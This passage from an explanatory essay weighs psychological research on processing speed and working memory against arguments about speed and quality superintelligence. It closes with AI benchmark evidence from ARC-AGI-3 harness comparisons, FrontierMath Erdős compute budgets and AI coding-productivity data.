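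Gonthier found that a deadline can lower scores even when it leaves people enough time. Nearly all the students with no limit finished within 20 minutes. Students with a 20-minute limit used only about half their time, and solved 9.2 puzzles on average, compared with 10.5 for those with no limit. They worked faster from the first puzzle, presumably because they couldn't know how long the later ones would take. A faster thinker who could see the same countdown might hurry too, and lose some of the benefit of thinking faster.

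### Fast on easy puzzles, slow on hard ones

People who score well on reasoning tests aren't always the first to finish. Schirner and colleagues measured how long people took on each of 24 matrix puzzles, which got steadily harder and had no time limit. People with higher intelligence scores reached the correct answer sooner on the first eight puzzles but took longer on the other sixteen.

The test stopped after five wrong answers in a row, so high scorers attempted more of the hard puzzles, which would have raised their average time. To correct for this, Schirner and colleagues compared times on each puzzle separately. But they counted only correct answers, and a weak solver who gets a very hard puzzle right may have guessed, which is quick. Some of the difference in times on the hardest puzzles may therefore be between people who worked out the answer and people who guessed it.

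Gonthier's results suggest that guessing isn't the whole explanation, because he also included wrong answers. With no time limit, students who scored two standard deviations above average spent about 26 seconds longer per puzzle than those who scored two below. Most of the extra time went on hard puzzles. Students with more working memory capacity, and those who said they enjoyed thinking, also slowed down on hard puzzles. With a 10-minute limit, these differences largely disappeared.

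The time a person spends on a puzzle depends on how many steps they are willing and able to take, as well as on how long each step lasts, so someone who takes longer isn't necessarily thinking more slowly. If one person works through 40 steps at one second each, and another gives up after 15 steps at two seconds each, the first thinks twice as fast but takes 40 seconds instead of 30.

The pattern may change with difficulty because able people, like skilled readers, do many of the simpler steps automatically. Engelhardt and Goldhammer explain that harder problems have more steps that need deliberate attention. Someone who hurries these steps is more likely to get them wrong, especially if their working memory is already full.

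The extra time may not help much, even for able people. In Gonthier's experiment, time limits reduced response times most on the hardest puzzles, but accuracy fell by about as much on easy puzzles as on hard ones. If the extra time on hard puzzles had helped a lot, losing it should have lowered accuracy more on those puzzles.

### Storing items or linking them

Psychologists also disagree about which part of working memory makes it such a good predictor of reasoning. The simplest idea is that it is storage, because people who can hold more items lose fewer rules and partial answers while they work on a puzzle. The alternative is that reasoning depends on binding, or linking items to each other and to their roles.

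Suppose a red box is heavier than a blue one, and the blue one is heavier than a green one. To work out which box is heaviest, someone has to remember which box was heavier in each comparison, not just the three colours and the word "heavier". Chuderski argues that fluid intelligence may largely consist of building these links between items and their places in a relation, and keeping them stable.

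He points to evidence that discovering the rules of a matrix puzzle matters less than one might think. In two of three experiments, the correlation between matrix scores and working memory capacity rose after people were taught the rules. If capacity mainly helped people find the rules, the correlation should have fallen. People who know the rules still have to keep track of which shape plays which part in each rule. This supports the binding explanation, but they also have to store what they have worked out so far, which could also explain the result.

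According to Hagemann and colleagues, repeating a list of digits backwards is almost twice as closely related to intelligence as repeating one forwards. Both tasks involve storing digits, but reversing the order also means giving each digit a new position, which is a kind of binding. Because reversing the order also takes more control over attention, the comparison is stronger evidence against storage alone explaining the link with intelligence than it is for binding explaining it.

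Storage may still matter, however. Smolen and Chuderski cite studies in which simple memory tasks predicted fluid intelligence at least as well as tasks that needed attention control, as long as people couldn't rehearse or chunk the items. Ordinary digit lists may measure storage poorly because people rehearse and chunk the digits.

Many researchers have tried to test the storage theory by looking at harder puzzles. They reason that if the theory is right, capacity should predict success best on the puzzles with the most to remember. Several studies found that capacity predicts success about equally well on easy and hard puzzles, so the researchers who ran them rejected the theory.

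Smolen and Chuderski show that this argument doesn't work. If nearly everyone solves a puzzle, or nearly everyone fails, there is little variation for capacity to predict. If capacity followed a bell curve and alone decided who solved each puzzle, the correlation between capacity and success would be about 0.8 for a puzzle that half of people solve, but only 0.35 for one that 98% solve or 98% fail. The correlation should therefore rise and then fall as puzzles get harder, and Smolen and Chuderski found this pattern in a large sample. The same pattern would appear whether people were limited by storage, binding or attention.

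Being able to hold more items in working memory should directly help a reasoner if storage limits reasoning, but it might help no more than the detective's wall of 50 facts if the limit is the ability to bind items together.

### What one standard deviation is worth

With a correlation of 0.7 between capacity and reasoning, people whose capacity is one standard deviation above the mean should average 0.7 standard deviations above the mean in reasoning. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, that is 10.5 points. People with the same capacity would still differ in reasoning, with a standard deviation of about 11 points.

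Borter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 (ignoring the sign) for reaction time, which corresponds to a difference of about 6 points for each standard deviation. In Schirner and colleagues' data, the pattern-comparison test had a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to about 4 points.

These figures compare different people, so they don't show how much one person would gain from more capacity or more speed. The prediction works equally well in reverse. Someone whose reasoning is one standard deviation above average should have a capacity 0.7 standard deviations above average, but this doesn't mean that a course in logic would enlarge their working memory. People with high capacity may also try harder, be healthier or have had more practice at tests. If such differences produced 0.3 of the 0.7, raising a person's capacity by one standard deviation and changing nothing else would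 add 6 points instead of 10.5. The load experiments show that working memory contributes something to reasoning, so the gain is unlikely to be zero.

Predictions far outside the human range are even less reliable. Suppose the average adult can hold four chunks (Cowan's estimate), with a standard deviation of one (a guess). A reasoner with ten times the average capacity could hold 40 chunks, which is 36 standard deviations above average. At 10.5 IQ points per standard deviation, that would add 378 points, for an IQ of 478. That number has no meaning, because IQ describes how a person ranks against other people, and the top scorer among eight billion would have an IQ of only about 195. More importantly, nobody in the data could hold much more than six chunks, so the studies can't show whether the benefits of capacity continue at the same rate up to 40, stop at eight because most puzzles need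 no more, or grow as new methods become possible.

The predicted gain from greater speed even depends on the units used to measure speed. In Borter and colleagues' four-box task, the average reaction time was 402 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 67. The fastest person took 224 milliseconds, which is less than twice as fast as average. Someone ten times as fast as average would take about 40 milliseconds, or 5.4 standard deviations below the mean. At about 6.3 IQ points per standard deviation, the predicted gain is 34 points.

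But we could equally well measure speed in responses per second. The average person makes about 2.5, and if the standard deviation is the same percentage of the average as before, it is about 0.4. Someone ten times as fast makes about 25, which is 54 standard deviations above average, so the predicted gain is 340 points, ten times the earlier prediction. Both calculations describe people about equally well within the human range, so data from people can't show which prediction is closer to the truth for a reasoner ten times as fast.

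## Arguments and observations about faster artificial reasoners

Philosophers and AI researchers have tried to work out by argument what a reasoner far outside the human range would achieve, and recent AI systems provide some evidence.

### A dog that thinks faster

In a 1993 essay on machine intelligence, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would produce any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He clearly thought not, though he allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might give a different result.

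The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the two kinds of improvement. As Sotala explains in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Bostrom's "speed superintelligence" thinks faster than humans, while his "quality superintelligence" is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. As one illustration of quality, Bostrom notes that some animals can't acquire human abilities even when people train them intensively and give them the same opportunities to learn as a person.

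Vinge's argument is convincing about dogs, but it's less clear what follows for people. Unlike dogs, people sometimes invent a notation or notice that their way of looking at a problem has failed, as with the colours on the mutilated chessboard. Over the last thousand years, people with much the same brains as their ancestors invented calculus and the computer, so a thousand years of human thought can produce something new. But that took millions of people, who could correct each other and run experiments. One person thinking alone for a thousand years might spend most of that time going over the same ideas.

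Bostrom also argues that a speed superintelligence could eventually build a quality superintelligence. If so, speed might indirectly be enough to solve any solvable problem. This works only for a mind that is already good enough to design a better one, so it would not work for the sped-up dog in Vinge's example.

### Three causes and six steps

Sotala is more interested in memory than in speed. He starts from the work of Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts such as firefighters make decisions. Experts usually recognize what to do in a familiar situation without comparing options, but in an unfamiliar one they may mentally simulate how the situation arose or what would happen if they acted. According to Klein, these simulations usually involve no more than about three causes and six transitions between states, and he suspects that working memory sets this limit.

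Klein gives the example of a professor who predicted how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. His mental simulation used three causes (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) and a few steps. People with less expertise named only inflation and unemployment, ran no simulation and mostly followed their political leanings. The professor's forecast was largely right, but he expected the government to close unproductive factories more ruthlessly than it did.

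Sotala suggests that adding the government's caution as a fourth variable might have made the forecast considerably more accurate. An AI system with a larger working memory could include many more variables. It could also write out its simulation, then check each part against events and correct it. People often can't do this because their conclusions come to them as feelings, which are hard to inspect for errors. For example, one very successful amateur forecaster weighed several arguments about whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production, then reported that the answer "felt no-ish, 80%". He was right.

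Each extra cause adds more relations to keep track of. Three causes form three pairs that might affect each other, and ten form 45. Computer models already handle thousands of variables, but specialists build each one for a particular purpose. Sotala expects that combining very different models into a single simulation would take considerably more memory and computing power.

Sotala's evidence comes largely from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others, since some split only a few hours a day among many questions. He concludes that considering modestly more factors might make predictions much more accurate.

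The tournament results would be explained at least as well if the superforecasters used about as many factors as other people but chose better ones. The maze experiments showed how much it can help to choose well what to ignore, and someone who could hold forty factors in mind would still have to work out which forty matter.

The tournament also bears on whether a reasoner would gain from running several lines of thought at once. Forecasters who shared information in teams did better than those who worked alone. But team members each had to read much of the same material, and could share what they learned only as fast as they could write and read. An AI system could assign one process to Saudi Arabia's finances and another to world demand for oil, with both adding what they found to a shared memory. A third could keep track of the main question, which a person may lose sight of while researching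 a detail.

More working memory might also speed up learning. Sotala cites a study in which children learned a musical instrument faster if they already played another one. The researchers thought this was partly because reading music had become automatic, which left more working memory for the new instrument. A learner with much more capacity might not need to practise the component skills separately first.

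### Working memory isn't computer memory

Sotala explains that adding memory chips to a computer does not by itself give a mind running on it more working memory. If someone simulated a human brain on a computer and then doubled the computer's memory chips, the simulated person would still hold about four chunks in working memory. The extra chips would go unused because the limit comes from how the simulated brain works.

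He mentions a theory that people differ in working memory partly because some are better at separating relevant from irrelevant information. If so, enlarging working memory would mean redesigning the mind, which is closer to rewiring the dog in Vinge's example than to speeding it up.

Brain size can change quickly under natural selection. In his paper on self-improving machine intelligence, Yudkowsky argues that the evolution from chimpanzees to humans would therefore probably have been much faster if it had required only a bigger brain. He infers that the brain's organization also had to improve. Size does seem to matter somewhat, since Sotala cites a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and general intelligence in people.

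Giving an artificial reasoner "more memory" can mean at least two things. Adding storage is easy and lets it keep more records. Increasing how much information it can relate at once may require a different design, and nobody knows how difficult that would be for a mind like ours.

### Limits to prediction

Some critics argue that even a much better reasoner would gain little, because the world is too unpredictable. In an early draft of his paper, Sotala quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that every forecast eventually becomes too uncertain to use and that more computing power doesn't help beyond that point.

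Once a weather forecaster has made full use of the available data, thinking a thousand times faster won't extend the forecast without better measurements. Suppose a small error in measuring today's weather doubles every two days (an invented figure). Measuring a thousand times more precisely would add about 20 days of useful forecast, because the error would need about ten more doublings to grow as large.

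Sotala accepts that such limits exist but doubts that people are close to them. The superforecasters saw about three times as far ahead as other people, so the others, at least, had not reached the limit. How predictable something is also depends on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a proper theory. The superforecasters couldn't predict shocks such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they could predict some of the consequences of such events.

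I think his argument is correct but limited, because none of his examples involves faster thinking. Meteorologists improved their forecasts with a better theory and better instruments, and thinking faster without these would only have let them guess sooner.

### Waiting for experiments

Another objection is that knowledge comes from interacting with the world, which takes time however fast the reasoner is. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard uses this to argue against a sudden explosion in machine intelligence. Amdahl's law quantifies how much the time spent on such interaction limits the overall speedup.

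Yudkowsky's observation about laboratories closing overnight is one reply. Another, from Sotala, is that a reasoner can get feedback from existing records. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing. They guess a grandmaster's next move, then look it up. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from records of human games and by playing against itself.

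Computers can simulate chess and Go perfectly because these games have fixed rules, unlike human behaviour. Sotala concedes that simulating people would only show what the system's current theory predicts. The system would need outside data to test that theory, though he points out that the internet holds a huge supply of recorded conversation.

The reply works for questions that existing data can answer. If no patient has taken a new drug, there is no data on its effects after five years. A fast reasoner could choose a better drug to test and design a better trial, which might avoid several failed trials, but the trial it ran would still take five years.

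### Diminishing returns

Sotala thinks the returns to greater intelligence probably diminish sharply at some point but sees no reason for that point to be at the human level. The size of the birth canal and the energy a brain uses both limit human intelligence, and neither has anything to do with how useful more intelligence would be.

He adds evidence from a 50-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people. Even within the top 1% of ability, about 7.5% of the highest quarter earned patents, compared with 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 1% of the general population. In a group selected at the level of one person in 10,000, the figure was 19%. Greater ability seems to keep improving results throughout the human range. But as with other comparisons between people, the most able may also have been more interested in science or have gone to better universities, and patents go to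 whoever comes first.

Yudkowsky compares humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are about a quarter the size of ours. If every equal step in ability required a brain ten times as large, a fourfold increase would have added only about 0.6 of a step, which is hard to reconcile with the difference between using sticks to catch termites and landing on the Moon. He concludes that ability doesn't always require exponentially more hardware.

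Some of that difference comes from language and knowledge that people have passed on for thousands of years. A human raised alone in a forest wouldn't get to the Moon either. The argument also gives little evidence for the benefits of speed, because Yudkowsky himself thinks the human brain is better designed as well as larger.

### The same model with a better memory

Researchers can control how much of its earlier work an AI system keeps, which they can't easily do with people. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and scores higher for completing levels in fewer actions.

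ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares two "harnesses", the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

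| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 points. With the Provider Adapter, it added less than one. A model that loses its earlier reasoning can partly make up for this by working things out again, much as someone who forgets 282 can repeat the multiplication. When it keeps the reasoning, it has less to redo. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort beat the standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points. (The scores near 100% can't rise much further, so harder games might still have rewarded extra reasoning.)

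Better memory also saved time. The model solved 167 cases with both harnesses, counting each game at each level of effort as a separate case. In these cases, it was about 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter and used 49% fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write). The same change made some games quicker to solve and others solvable in practice, as we would expect if lost work were the main obstacle.

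*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that shows more of the mechanism, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every action, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest parts too. The model therefore had to interpret the game afresh on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an interest in attributing low scores to the harness rather than its model, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra point the same way.

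This comparison isolates memory better than any comparison between people, because the model and the games stay the same. But the Provider Adapter makes two changes at once, and ARC Prize doesn't give separate scores for each. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their past reasoning available, so a model that loses access to it may do worse than one trained to work without it.

The memory involved is also closer to a notebook than to human working memory. Both harnesses affect what the model can look back at, but neither directly changes how many relations it can combine in one step. The experiment is therefore best compared with cognitive offloading. Letting students build their answers on the screen helped only modestly with matrix puzzles, but each puzzle had only three rules. A player who must discover everything in a long game has far more intermediate results to lose.

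The content of the model's notes also mattered. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for each game. A line such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded where the player was, what it was carrying and which way it faced. The notation resembles Sidney Smith's recoding of binary digits.

Comparing scores between harnesses is risky because they can differ in more than memory. A harness may also supply tools or strategies. In a separate setup that let Astra run its own code, for instance, Astra wrote a program to solve mazes. Strands Agents claims that its harness raised the score of Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, from 30.16% to 99.95%, but that is a vendor's figure for its own product.

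Using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they succeeded. The result bears on the objection about waiting for experiments, because a reasoner that learns more from each trial needs fewer trials, which reduces the waiting time that Amdahl's law treats as fixed. However, the games have simple, predictable rules, unlike most laboratories.

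### Eleven times the budget

Giving a model more computation is roughly like giving a person more time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is an unusually open record of what extra computation achieved in mathematics. The test has 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. It gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 of computation and 72 hours.

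A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, after about 15 and 16 hours of work. Four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and brought the total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test. Each doubling of spending therefore added just under one solved problem on average.

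The costs of the individual solutions are more informative:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved the two easiest problems every time. The other three it solved took somewhat more than $300 and some luck. A limit of about $620 would have allowed at least one success on each of the five. On the remaining problems, all 172 attempts failed, even though they cost over $1,000 each on average. This resembles the extra-time studies, where more time helped with problems just beyond the limit and did little for the rest.

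Epoch AI warns that the extra attempts weren't a controlled experiment, because the budgets, setup and number of attempts all varied. Drawing a real curve would require a planned series of budgets. A failure may also mean that the model found a proof but couldn't write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

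Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems Astra failed to solve had solutions by 29 October. Many of these came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month, using a model it hadn't released. AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtain such results, so it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from more computation.

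Comparing Astra's 15 hours with the decades these problems stayed open would give the wrong speed-up, because nobody worked on them continuously for decades. No one recorded how many hours mathematicians did spend.

### More code, few more releases

Software development gives a rough idea of how much a whole job improves when one part of it gets faster. *AI boosts worker productivity*, a September 2026 report from MIT Sloan, describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

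If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else stayed the same, a 30% increase in releases would mean that coding had taken up about 36% of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. This is a crude estimate, because the 180% increase is the top of a range and measures activity, which isn't the same as speed. Developers may also have put more into each release, or written a lot of code that wasn't worth releasing. But deciding what to build, testing it and persuading people to use it also take time, which faster coding doesn't reduce.

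### Why none of these systems is a fast human

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda and colleagues gave people and language models several kinds of reasoning problem, and measured how long people took and how many tokens the models wrote before answering. The models generally wrote more on problems that took people longer, and the kinds of task that were most demanding for people tended to be the most demanding for the models too.

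This correlation suggests that some problems need more steps for almost any reasoner. It doesn't show that the steps are the same, because two quite different methods could both need more steps on the same problems. Tokens also measure the amount of work and not its speed, since a faster chip produces the same tokens in less time.

Language models can also lose track of information in a way that resembles human forgetting. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), Wang and Sun gave models a series of values for the same labels, each replacing the one before, and asked for the latest. The more old values there were, the more often the models gave one of them by mistake, even though the right answer appeared just before the question. The whole list was still in the text, so in human terms this is interference rather than decay, and running the same model faster wouldn't help. Newer models may do better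 on this test, but it shows that a system can have a vast amount of text available and still fail to use the right part of it.

The differences between AI models and a faster human are at least as important as the similarities. In Epoch AI's test, each model could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Quanta Magazine reports that one recent AI solution to an open problem used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to that problem before. A mathematician who knew both fields might have found the solution at ordinary human speed, whereas a much faster one who knew only one of the fields would first have had to learn the other.

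Running the same model on faster chips, with nothing else changed, would be a uniform speed-up. The model would write the same proofs and make the same mistakes, only sooner. The experiments with Astra changed what the model could remember or how much computation it could use, so they did not test this kind of speed-up.
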